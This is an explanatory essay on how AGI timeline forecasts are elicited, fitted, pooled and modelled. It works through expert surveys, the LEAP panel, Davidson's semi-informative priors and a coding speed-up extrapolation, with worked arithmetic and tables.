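The Denver forecasters were unusual in having well-calibrated intervals. Falconer and colleagues cite research in which as few as 65% of people's 95% intervals contained the true value, a miss rate of about seven in 20 rather than the one in 20 expected from calibrated forecasters.

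Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman studied the problem in 2004 with questions such as the year of the first hot-air balloon flight. Intervals were sometimes only 40% as wide as they needed to be. The error was smaller when people answered separate questions about the low and high ends instead of stating a range. A plausible reason is that people search for different evidence when answering each question. Ruth thinks about rapid progress when asked for an early date and about obstacles when asked for a late one.

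In 2010 Uriel Haran, Don Moore and Carey Morewedge tested another remedy. They divided the whole range of possible answers into bins and asked people for the probability of each, much as the roulette method does with chips. The resulting distributions were less overconfident than ordinary 90% intervals. People who had done this also gave better ordinary intervals afterwards. Part of the improvement may come from the tendency to spread probability evenly over bins, which would widen a distribution that was too narrow.

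Feedback can help too. For decades, the Denver forecasters had learned the actual temperature within about a day. Ruth has never seen the outcome of an AGI forecast. She could practise on other questions, but that would show only whether she is overconfident in general.

If Ruth's interval from 2030 to 2050 is too narrow, widening it need not move her median. The early end can move back by at most four years, but the late end has no such limit, so most of the extra years would come after 2050.

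The choice between an interview and a form may also matter. Stael von Holstein and Matheson say that interviews typically take 30 to 90 minutes, and that questionnaires completed without an interviewer usually lead to serious biases. They found that computer interviews almost always produced distributions too concentrated around the middle. Their evidence is mainly their own experience as interviewers. Published AGI forecasts seldom come from anything like their procedure.

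### How three points become a curve

Suppose Ruth fills in a form that asks only for her quartiles. She answers 2030, 2035 and 2050, and an analyst wants a complete curve. The simplest method is to join the points with straight lines, starting from 0% at the end of 2026. Ruth gave no point after 2050, so the analyst might extend the last line at the same slope, which reaches 100% at the end of 2065.

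Another method is to choose a family of smooth curves and find the member that fits best. A common choice for waiting times is the gamma distribution, whose density t years from now is

$$f(t) = \frac{t^{k-1}e^{-t/\theta}}{\Gamma(k)\,\theta^k}.$$

The number k controls the shape, θ stretches the curve along the time axis, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability 100%. A gamma curve has only two numbers to adjust, so it can match two of Ruth's answers exactly, but usually not all three. Matching her 25% and 50% quantiles requires a k of about 1.12 and a θ of about 11 years, while matching her 50% and 75% quantiles requires a k of about 0.57 and a θ of about 31 years.

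| By the end of | Ruth's own view | Straight lines | Gamma matching 25% and 50% | Gamma matching 50% and 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 10% | 13% | 13% | 23% |
| 2030 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 33% |
| 2035 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2050 | 75% | 75% | 86% | 75% |
| 2075 | not asked | 100% | 98% | 91% |
| 2100 | not asked | 100% | 99.8% | 96% |
| Ever | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

All three curves have the same median, so the median alone doesn't show how greatly their tails differ. The first gamma curve gives about a 1 in 600 chance that AGI will not have arrived by 2100, although Ruth gives that outcome at least 10%. The second gamma curve more than doubles her probability for 2028. It also makes AGI more likely to arrive tomorrow than on any later day, which Ruth never said.

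The analyst could fix one fault by asking separately about "never" and fitting a curve only to the other 90%. That would preserve Ruth's 90% ceiling, but the analyst would still be choosing the shape of the curve after 2050.

The same problem has occurred with real forecasts. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI, a large survey of AI researchers, collects three points per question from each person, and its earlier analyses fitted a gamma distribution to them. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found that some of the fitted curves matched two answers closely but did not fit the third. For example, one respondent had given a 90% chance that the event would happen within 150 years, but the probability on the fitted curve was 99.98%.

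The cause was partly the rule for choosing the best curve, which minimised the squared differences between stated and fitted probabilities. Under that rule, turning 90% into 99.98% is about as bad as turning 50% into 60%. But the first change raises the odds from 9 to 1 to several thousand to 1, while the second raises them only from evens to 3 to 2. Adamczewski recommends the logarithmic loss instead,

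$$L = -\sum_i \left[p_i \log \hat p_i + (1-p_i)\log(1-\hat p_i)\right],$$

where p<sub>i</sub> is a stated probability and p̂<sub>i</sub> is the fitted one. Measured from a perfect fit, this rule penalises the first change about 26 times as heavily as the second. He also tried flexible curves that pass through all three answers.

Neither change made much difference to the survey's pooled curve, probably because most of the individual fits had been acceptable. The choice of curve may therefore hardly matter for a group's median, but it matters much more for estimating what one person thinks about the next two years or the next century. Adamczewski points out that the respondents typed numbers into boxes and never saw the curves that analysts later drew for them.

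### Fourteen people draw their own curves

In August 2020, users of the online forum LessWrong drew their own full distributions with Elicit, which was then a forecasting tool from the research organisation Ought. Users chose as many time periods as they liked and entered the probability of AGI arriving in each. Elicit turned the entries into a curve, which users could post and lay over other people's. The scale ran from January 2021 to January 2100, with a single category for everything later, including "never".

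Fourteen people posted forecasts, using somewhat different definitions of human-level AGI. Ought's combined curve, which gave more weight to forecasts with more votes, had a median in June 2047 and a mode in November 2033. The individual medians ranged from June 2030 to after 2100. These dates are now mainly of historical interest, but the exchange shows what people can learn from a complete curve.

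One participant built a distribution from two parts. The first gave a 25% probability to existing methods leading to AGI, most likely between 2024 and 2037. The participant got the 25% by multiplying the chances of three successive steps: 3/4 for a language model with human-level ability, 2/3 for adding vision and 1/2 for adding the ability to act. The second part was for the case where AGI needs new breakthroughs, and the participant spread the remaining 75% over the rest of the century and beyond.

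The result had a sharp peak around 2030, which another user called suspicious. The participant defended it by arguing that if existing methods were going to work, they would probably do so within about 13 years, and that after that they would probably have hit a limit. The tank forecaster could give the same kind of explanation for two peaks. Nobody would have had a reason to ask for this explanation if the participant had filled in a form with only three quantiles.

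Other odd shapes had less to do with AI. One curve implied that if AGI had not arrived by 2080, it probably never would, and a reader suspected this came from using too few bins. Another participant accidentally put probability in 2080–2100 that belonged after 2100. The participant who made the two-part forecast had meant the later part to be flat, but Elicit's smoothing made it slope downwards. He noticed this only when someone at Ought recalculated the curve. He then thought the flat version looked slightly odd, and decided another participant's forecast was a better starting point for that part.

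## How much do a survey's wording and pooling change its median?

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has also compared question formats, but for forecasts about AI. It has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times since 2016, though nobody can check the answers yet. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues.

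The forecasts from that round are out of date, since respondents answered less than a year after ChatGPT's release. But AI Impacts randomly assigned different versions of its questions, so the survey still shows how much answers depend on how a question is asked.

### Seventeen years or thirty-four

One question was about high-level machine intelligence, defined as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

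A random half of the respondents got fixed-probability questions and said how many years it would take for the probability of an event to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half got fixed-date questions and gave the probability that the event would happen within 10, 20 and 40 years. Everyone kept the same format for the whole survey.

The pooled fixed-probability answers reached 50% after 17 years, in 2040, while the pooled fixed-date answers reached it after 34 years, in 2057. Random differences between the two groups are very unlikely to explain the gap, and fixed dates had also produced later forecasts in 2016 and 2022. AI Impacts combined the two halves to get its published date of 2047. Using only one format would have made that date about seven years earlier or ten years later.

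The raw answers in Adamczewski's reanalysis show the same effect without any curve fitting. Respondents asked for the probability of high-level machine intelligence within 20 years gave a median of 30%, while those asked how long the probability would take to reach 50% gave a median of 20 years. For the automation of retail sales jobs, the median fixed-date respondent gave a 50% chance by 2043, while about 85% of the fixed-probability respondents named 2043 or an earlier year.

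It is unclear why fixed dates lead to later forecasts, but one possibility is that the formats treat doubters differently. Someone who thinks there is only a 40% chance that machines will ever do every task can give low probabilities for all three dates. But they have no honest answer to "In how many years will it be 50% likely?", and may enter 50 or 100 to get past the question. In the preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) say they do not know which format is more accurate, so they give both equal weight.

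The 17-year gap between formats is larger than the 13-year drop that attracted the most attention, when the combined date moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. That drop was still real, because both surveys used the same mix of formats, and Grace and colleagues also found a significant drop among fixed-probability respondents alone. Comparisons between rounds are therefore more reliable than the date from any one round.

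### Every task and every occupation

A smaller group of 774 respondents answered a question about the "full automation of labor", defined as the point when machines could carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. They too were told to consider feasibility rather than adoption. The pooled forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2116, 69 years later than the date for machines doing every task.

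This order is backwards. A surgeon's work is presumably a task, if a complicated one, so a machine that can do every task can also do every occupation. Full automation of occupations should therefore come before full automation of tasks, or at the same time.

The gap has appeared in every round of the survey. The newest round dates from December 2024, and AI Impacts published it more than 18 months later, in 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, gives these dates.

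| Survey | 50% chance of every task | 50% chance of every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The date for occupations has also been much less stable. It moved 28 years later between the first two surveys, then 48 years earlier in the third.

Grace and colleagues say they do not know the reason, but they list several possible explanations, which have different consequences for anyone using the dates.

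Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, but this is unlikely to explain the gap between its median of 2047 and the median of 2116 for occupations. If it did, 2047 would be a date for a world without great wars or bans, and 2116 would be closer to what most readers want to know. In Adamczewski's recalculation, the curve for occupations reaches 20% in 2051, when the curve for tasks has already passed 50%. Suppose the two events are the same and undisrupted science gives a 50% chance of them by 2051. To bring that down to 20%, respondents would need to put at least 60% on a major disruption before then, because the remaining 40% of cases would alone contribute 0.4 × 50% = 20%. Few AI researchers are likely to have thought a major disruption that probable over the next 28 years.

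Respondents may also have pictured different events. "Every task" might suggest work at a computer, while "every occupation" might suggest plumbers and nurses. Or they may have taken a task to be something short and well specified, like the survey's examples of folding laundry and building a payment website, whereas most jobs include duties that nobody has written down. Some may have ignored the instruction about feasibility and estimated when employers would replace all workers. In any of these cases, both dates could be reasonable because they would refer to different events, and a reader would have to decide which event matters.

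The order of the questions may also explain the gap between 2047 and 2116. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also named an existing job that they expected to be among the last automated, most often in computing and mathematics, followed by the sciences. Thinking about hard cases can correct a careless first answer, but these respondents thought only about obstacles, and one-sided scenarios can push probabilities too far. If question order is responsible, 2047 may be too early because people didn't consider hard cases such as surgeons, and 2116 may be too late because people focused too heavily on them.

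Many respondents may also have had no settled view. Smallcastle gave three probabilities for one event within about an hour, even though he knew his market well. Adamczewski acknowledges that a purist might call expert opinion here "undefined or unstable" rather than divided.

An experiment could separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time, for example by adding the assumption about disruption to the question on occupations. AI Impacts has kept its questions almost identical so that it can measure change between rounds. According to its *FAQ* (2025) on the survey's methods, it tested the questions beforehand by having people talk aloud about what each one meant as they answered. After finding that answers depend on wording, it kept all the versions. I think several causes contribute, but no one has measured how much each one does.

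Readers usually see only the earlier date. Of 20 articles Adamczewski checked that cited the 2023 results, seven quoted a date for human-level AI. Six of those gave only the date for tasks, and one gave both dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, also leads with 2047, though it later warns that other wordings produce substantially different results.

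### Two forecasters and two pooled medians

Even when everyone answers the same question, an analyst has to choose how to combine their answers. Suppose Edith spreads all her probability for AGI's arrival evenly over the eight years from the start of 2027 to the start of 2035, and Leo spreads all of his evenly over the 40 years from the start of 2035 to the start of 2075. Edith's median is the start of 2031 and Leo's is the start of 2055.

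One way to pool them is to average their probabilities at each date. If F<sub>E</sub>(t) and F<sub>L</sub>(t) are their cumulative curves, the pooled curve is

$$F(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[F_E(t) + F_L(t)\right].$$

At the start of 2035, Edith's curve has reached 100% and Leo's is still at 0%. Their average is 50%, so the pooled median is 2035.

The other way is to average their dates at each probability. If Q<sub>E</sub>(p) and Q<sub>L</sub>(p) are the dates at which their curves reach probability p, the pooled date is

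$$Q(p) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[Q_E(p) + Q_L(p)\right].$$

At 50%, this gives 2043, halfway between 2031 and 2055. The two methods produce medians eight years apart from the same opinions.

| | 10% quantile | Median | 90% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edith | 2028 | 2031 | 2034 |
| Leo | 2039 | 2055 | 2071 |
| Average of probabilities | 2029 | 2035 | 2067 |
| Average of dates | 2033 | 2043 | 2053 |

Averaging probabilities amounts to tossing a coin to decide whether to believe Edith or Leo. It suits an analyst who thinks that one of them is right but can't tell which, and it keeps the full range of both forecasts. Averaging dates produces a compromise forecast that spreads probability evenly from 2031 to 2055. It gives no probability to dates before 2031, where Edith puts half of hers, or after 2055, where Leo puts half of his. This compromise makes more sense if Edith and Leo hold much the same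 view and differ mainly because of careless errors in the dates they give.

The second method, averaging medians, doesn't work when a forecaster gives "never" more than 50%. If Leo gave it 60%, he would have no median date to average with Edith's, but averaging their probabilities would still work.

With three or more people, an analyst can also take the middle answer. Suppose Mia joins them and spreads her probability evenly from the start of 2030 to the start of 2050. The three medians are then 2031, 2040 and 2055, so the middle one is 2040. Taking the middle probability gives the same result, because by 2040 Edith is at 100%, Mia at 50% and Leo at 12.5%. Averaging the probabilities instead gives a median of 2038, and averaging the dates gives 2042.

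Very late answers make the mean date useless in a large survey. In 2023 the fixed-probability respondents gave a median of 70 years for a 50% chance of automating every occupation, but a mean of about 784,000 years. The gap was smaller in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public. When members of the public predicted the public's answer to one of its fixed-probability questions, the mean was 2118 and the median was 2050.

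Averages of probabilities have the opposite weakness, because they barely change when a forecast goes from unlikely to extremely unlikely. Adamczewski compares a pair of forecasts of 1% and 10% with a pair of 0.1% and 10%. The averages are 5.5% and 5.05%, although the lower forecast is ten times smaller in the second pair. Some statisticians prefer to convert the two probabilities to odds, multiply them, take the square root and convert the result back to a probability, which gives about 3.2% for the first pair and 1.0% for the second. This method fails if anyone answers 0% or 100%, as many of the survey's respondents did, since a single 0% makes the pooled figure zero.

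### Adamczewski's combined date

Grace and colleagues averaged the probabilities from everyone's fitted curves. Adamczewski instead took the median of people's probabilities at each date. He also treated tasks and occupations as two wordings of one question and gave them equal weight. He used his flexible curves too, but they made little difference.

His combined curve gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The published method gives 20% by 2031 and 80% by 2110 for tasks, and 20% by 2051 and 80% by 2843 for occupations.

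The year 2843 comes from averaging the individual curves. The average can't rise above 80% while a fifth of them are still near zero, so a minority with very late forecasts can hold it below that level for centuries. The median person's curve doesn't depend on how extreme the minority's forecasts are. It starts below the average and later rises above it, because a few very early forecasts raise the average at first and a few very late ones lower it afterward. The median person's curve therefore looks more confident than the average, with its probability concentrated in fewer years.

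That confidence can be misleading when people fall into two camps. Adamczewski found that one large cluster of respondents thought it almost impossible that every occupation would be automated by 2080 or 2100, while another thought it almost certain. When the camps are nearly equal in size, a few people switching sides could move the median probability from close to 0% to close to 100%. He has "very low" confidence that the median improves on the mean, and says he chose the median mainly because it gives the same answer for dates and for probabilities.

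Merging tasks and occupations is more contentious. If the two questions describe different events, the merged date of 2073 is not a forecast of either. Adamczewski defends merging them because readers will remember a single date whatever the researchers do, and publishing two lets readers pick the one they like. He also points out that the published dates already merge the two formats, whose results differ by 17 years. This is a reasonable argument for publicizing one date, but it doesn't make 2073 more accurate.

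His advice on presentation is easier to accept. He would drop the median from short summaries and report that experts think full automation is 20% likely by 2048 and 80% likely by 2103. He would also show how much individuals differ. The middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048, and from 25% to 100% for 2103. The narrow band around the pooled curve in the published charts shows only how precisely the survey measured the average, though some readers may take it for the range of expert opinion. The band shrinks as more people respond, even if they disagree just as much.

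### Who answers

The mix of respondents also affects a pooled median. Suppose 100 people each give either Edith's forecast or Leo's, and the analyst averages their probabilities. The median falls in 2033 if 60 of them give Edith's forecast, and in 2041 if 60 give Leo's.

Some groups differ in this way. In 2023, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the others did, according to Grace and colleagues, and AI Impacts found that they were 84% as likely as the average invitee to respond. A fully representative sample would therefore have given a slightly earlier date. The 2024 survey probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, according to Portfolio, because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds names. About 10% of the people invited to the 2024 survey responded.

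Other groups of respondents have given much earlier dates. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey in which half the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. With some simplification, Epoch calls them junior AI professionals whose views are common among people who work on AI safety.

In October 2026 the news outlet Cybernews polled 103 researchers who had contributed to papers on AI. The Romanian site Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% of them thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. The median answer is therefore three to five years, or roughly 2029 to 2031. The poll was small, it gave respondents fixed periods to choose from, and its definition of AGI required only a wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of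 a well-trained person, which is far less demanding than doing every task at lower cost. For these reasons, it doesn't show that researchers' forecasts have moved a decade earlier since 2024.

### When a share of votes becomes a probability

Researchers can also change a result after collecting the answers by describing a different question from the one they asked. This happened with the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025. Every month, LEAP surveys more than 300 experts, along with members of the public and 60 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments.

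In the first wave, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer by itself. The survey then asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The experts' average answers were 23% for rapid and 28% for slow. In *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the Institute originally reported the 23% as the average expert's probability for the rapid scenario.

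One of Yarrow Bouchard's complaints in the forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) was that the report left out the words "best matching". Panelists had to pick one of three scenarios, so a future in which AI stalled completely would count as slow progress, and one somewhat short of the rapid scenario might still count as rapid.

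A deeper problem was that a predicted share of votes differs from a probability. An election forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. Similarly, a panelist who sees a 23% chance of rapid progress, and expects the whole panel to recognise it if it comes, would be right to answer 23%. So would a panelist who is certain that progress will be moderate and equally certain that 23% of the panel will call it rapid anyway.

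The pseudonymous blogger titotal (2025), in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked out how far the figures can diverge. Take a panelist who gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She thinks the panel's most common choice will be "rapid" with 90% probability if progress is rapid, and with 20% probability if it is not. Her probability that the panel will choose "rapid" is then

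$$0.23 \times 0.90 + 0.77 \times 0.20 = 36\%.$$

The survey asked for a share of the panel, so her best answer can differ from her 23%. If she expects 90% of panelists to say "rapid" in one case and 20% in the other, her best answer depends on how the Institute scores it. LEAP uses a penalty that grows with the square of the error, so she should give the probability-weighted average, 36%. If the penalty instead grew in proportion to the error, she should give the more likely share, 20%.

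Few people would do this arithmetic in the middle of a long survey, and the question ran to three and a half pages. One panelist, the superforecaster David Mathers, said he had misread it. Others may have done the same and simply given their probability of rapid progress, though nobody knows how many. The original description was accurate for any who did.

The Institute quickly accepted the point about "best matching". By 2 December 2025 it had also rewritten the report and the post, which now say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. It defended the question itself on the grounds that people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but the panel's votes can be counted and the forecasts scored against them. Ezra Karger of the Institute added that asking about the panel is useful even with a respondent who will call progress rapid whatever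 happens, because that person can still sensibly predict what everyone else will say. He also said that the error had no large effect on the report's five main findings, each of which had other support, and titotal called this fair.

Bouchard also objected that the slow scenario already assumed a lot of progress, which could have anchored panelists to optimistic expectations. One of the report's authors replied that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. The only way to measure such an effect is to give another random group a different set of scenarios, as AI Impacts does with its question formats. This is worth testing because wording effects can be large. In a 2023 survey about human extinction by 2100, the Institute got a median answer of 5% when the question asked for a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when it asked for odds of "1 in X" and listed examples such as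 being struck by lightning. The report's author considers this a problem specific to very small probabilities, which may be right, but both versions asked about the same event.

titotal's remedy is to ask panelists directly for the probability of each scenario, and then to ask separately how they expect the panel to vote. The direct answer shows what they believe about AI, and the Institute can score the other one in 2030.

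## Can a median date be derived from first principles?

A survey respondent can answer "20 years" without knowing where the number came from, whereas a model calculates a distribution from stated assumptions using fixed arithmetic that anyone can repeat. If the assumptions were secure, forecasters wouldn't need to ask people for their judgment. Two models show how far this approach can go. One uses almost no information about AI, and the other relies on recent data from AI companies.

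### Sixty-four years without AGI

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference, which most people treat as the start of AI research. Since then, this person has received only yearly updates on how much effort goes into AI and the news that AGI has not arrived. Davidson asked what probability they should give to AGI by some later date, defining AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

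Pierre-Simon Laplace had a rule for a similar problem, the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow given only that it has risen every day before. He treated each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and assumed that every possible value of that chance was equally likely at the start. If each of the 64 years from 1957 to 2020 counts as one failed trial for AGI, his rule gives a 1 in 66 chance that AGI arrives in 2021 and a 20% chance that it arrives by the end of 2036.

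The trouble is what the rule implies about 1956. It gives AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and a 91% chance in the first ten, although ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. Davidson keeps Laplace's structure but replaces the 50% with a much smaller first-year chance, f. After n failed years, the chance of success in the next year is

$$\frac{1}{1/f + n}.$$

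A forecaster who sets f at 1/300 already expects a long wait, so 64 years of failure lower their estimate of the annual chance only to 1/364.

To get the chance of AGI by 2036, Davidson multiplies the chances of failure for the 16 years from 2021. Most of the terms cancel:

$$\frac{363}{364} \times \frac{364}{365} \times \cdots \times \frac{378}{379} = \frac{363}{379} = 95.8\%.$$

That leaves a 4.2% chance of success. The same cancellation gives a median of 1/f + n − 1 more years, the point at which the chance of continued failure falls to one half. For f = 1/300, the median is 363 years.

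| First-year chance | AGI by the end of 2036 | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 12% | 2133 |
| 1/100 | 9% | 2183 |
| 1/300 | 4% | 2383 |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 3083 |

Each failed year also adds a year to the median wait, so the median date moves two years later for every year that passes. Because 1/f can't be less than 1, a calculation made at the end of 2020 couldn't have put the median before the end of 2084, however high the first-year chance. Anyone whose median was earlier must have been using information that this formula leaves out, or counting something other than years.

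### Choosing the first-year chance

The dates in the table span more than nine centuries, so the result depends almost entirely on f. Davidson chooses f using reference classes, which are groups of past cases that resemble the new one in some way.

He thinks the most informative class is ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was explicitly trying to build. He lists 11 successes, with a median completion time of 75 years. Because the list leaves out fields that failed, he cautiously estimates that such a field has a 25% chance of succeeding in its first 100 years, which corresponds to an f of 1/300. A more optimistic estimate, a 50% chance within 50 years, corresponds to 1/50.

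Davidson reached the 25% by judgment, in answer to a fixed-date question. That question is easier than Ruth's because it concerns research fields in general and there are some historical cases to compare, but it is still one that an interviewer could have asked with a probability wheel.

Davidson's other reference classes give different figures. Notable mathematical conjectures have about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year. This class has the best data, but he considers it the least informative, because proving a theorem may have little in common with building AGI. Technologies that transformed work and society are rare enough to suggest an f below 1/130. Finally, scientists are trying to build many transformative technologies at once, and a high f for all of them would imply implausibly many inventions. This puts f below 1/100 or below 1/300, depending on how many he considers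 plausible.

Davidson calls all these arguments fairly weak. He favours an f between 1/1000 and 1/100, would pick about 1/300 if he had to, and thinks a reasonable person could differ from his figures by a factor of three or more. Tripling f moves the median from 2383 to about 2183, and dividing it by three moves the median to about 2983.

He also says that he sometimes judged the inputs by whether they led to a reasonable probability of AGI. This is a sensible way to make one's opinions consistent, and Steel did something similar when he showed Smallcastle his contradictory answers. But it means that he relied partly on an opinion about the date to choose the inputs that produced it.

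The start date matters less when f is small. Starting the count in 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable, raises the 2036 figure for f = 1/300 only from 4.2% to 4.8%. Counting something other than years has a larger effect. Davidson's central figure for 2036 is 8% if each trial is a 1% increase in the total work done by AI researchers, and 15% if it is a 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest systems. He expected both quantities to grow quickly, so a few years would contain many trials.

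For his own forecast, he gave a starting weight of 30% to each way of counting and 10% to AGI being impossible, which he says he chose by intuition. The result is an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100, though anything from 1% to 18% is plausible for 2036. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), an illustrated guide to the model, puts the model's 10% quantile at about 2044 and its median after 2100.

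One objection is that research doesn't have a constant chance of success each year, since early work usually makes later success more likely. Davidson therefore tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. These models gave much lower chances early on, but after a few decades they agreed with the simpler model to within a factor of two. By then all but one of the steps might be finished, and neither model includes any information about how many remain.

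The main limitation is that the isolated person doesn't know that AI systems can write software or prove theorems. Davidson offered the result as a starting point to be updated on such evidence, and someone who has followed AI up to late 2026 has a great deal of it. The model is still useful against the common argument that decades of failure make early AGI very unlikely. Under its assumptions, someone can put the probability of AGI by 2036 much below 5% only if they would have expected in 1956 that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

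### From twice as fast to twenty times

The AI Futures Project, a research group best known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, uses the evidence that Davidson left out. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead describe what they consider the best simple model for predicting when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Such an AI could arrive well before AGI, since most jobs are not programming.

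The model follows the coding speed-up, meaning how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. A speed-up of 1x means that AI is no help, so the model subtracts 1 and assumes that the remainder grows exponentially. If s is the speed-up now, U is the speed-up at full automation and d is the time the remainder takes to double, the wait is

$$d \times \log_2\frac{U-1}{s-1}.$$

Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were a speed-up of 2x now, a speed-up of 20x at full automation, and a doubling time of 5 months for the speed-up minus 1. That quantity has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. On these estimates, counting from mid-August 2026, the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028.

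| Inputs | Wait in months | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 | May 2028 |
| Doubling every 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling every 8 months | 34 | June 2029 |
| Speed-up now 4x | 13 | September 2027 |
| Speed-up now 1.2x | 33 | May 2029 |
| 32x needed | 25 | September 2028 |
| 4x now, doubling every 3.5 months, 20x needed | 9 | May 2027 |
| 1.2x now, doubling every 8 months, 32x needed | 58 | June 2031 |

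The wait is proportional to the doubling time, so an estimate twice as long doubles the wait. Errors in the other two inputs generally matter less. Doubling the growth still needed, for example, adds only one doubling time, or 5 months. But when the present speed-up is close to 1x, even a small error in it can change the wait by that much, because going from 1.1x to 1.2x doubles the gain over 1x.

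### Which inputs has anyone measured?

The present speed-up has been partly measured, but the measurements disagree. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found a speed-up of between 1.04x and 1.2x in a study published in February 2026. METR considered these figures too low, because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In April, employees at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported an average of 4x. Kokotajlo's estimate of 2x reflects his judgment of how much to trust each source.

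The doubling time is based on two of Anthropic's staff surveys. The reported speed-up rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the gain above 1x grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Because the later survey concerned an unusually strong model, Lifland and his co-authors adjusted the doubling time to 3.5 months. Kokotajlo then lengthened it to 5 months, partly out of respect for colleagues who felt that growth had been slower.

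Employees may exaggerate how much AI helps them. As the August post argues, this wouldn't affect the doubling time much unless the exaggeration had been growing. But the two survey figures aren't directly comparable. According to a footnote, the 1.25x was the median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, whereas the 4x was a geometric mean. The doubling time is also sensitive to the lower figure. If the first group had reported 1.5x instead of 1.25x, the uncorrected doubling time would have been 2.7 months, about 40% longer.

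Full automation hasn't happened, so nobody has measured the speed-up at that point. The project's full model gives 32x in the median case, and Kokotajlo lowered this to 20x because AI can do coding tasks less efficiently than people do. A commenter objected that a speed-up of human engineers, however large, doesn't show that AI can work without them.

The full model avoids this problem by tracking the share of coding tasks that AI can do. It assumes this share will eventually reach 100%, because the authors find it unrealistic that people would stay better than AI at some important coding tasks forever. This assumption is probably right, but the date depends on how soon AI masters the last few tasks.

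In November 2026 METR published an 11-week investigation of Anthropic's internal data. Scores on a combined index of benchmarks had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports this alongside estimates from staff who used the strongest internal model, who said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If that 12-fold figure were a coding speed-up, full automation would be less than four months away under the simple model.

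According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated the staff reports as very weak evidence because employees answered with little effort and individual gains don't speed up a whole company by the same amount. The index may also overstate real progress because it covers tasks that are easy to check. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Outsiders can repeat the calculations in a model that uses such inputs, but they have to take the inputs on trust.

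### Three anchors for one date

The project's full model forecasts effective compute, which is the computing power used to train AI, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Turning that forecast into a date requires an estimate of how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. Each way of estimating that amount is called an anchor, and the project uses three, including the coding speed-up.

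The original anchor is METR's time horizon. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR grades tasks by how long they take human experts, which puts very easy and very hard tasks on one scale. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a given reliability, usually 50%. The modeller extrapolates the trend in time horizons until it reaches the horizon that full automation requires.

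Nobody knows what that horizon is. In the model's first version, Eli Lifland's estimate was 125 years of human work, whereas Kokotajlo's was 3 years, which he later cut to 1. If the horizon doubled every four months, getting from 1 year to 125 would take 28 months. The present horizon is also uncertain. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts it about 20 times higher on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks. At four months per doubling, that difference would take 17 months to cover.

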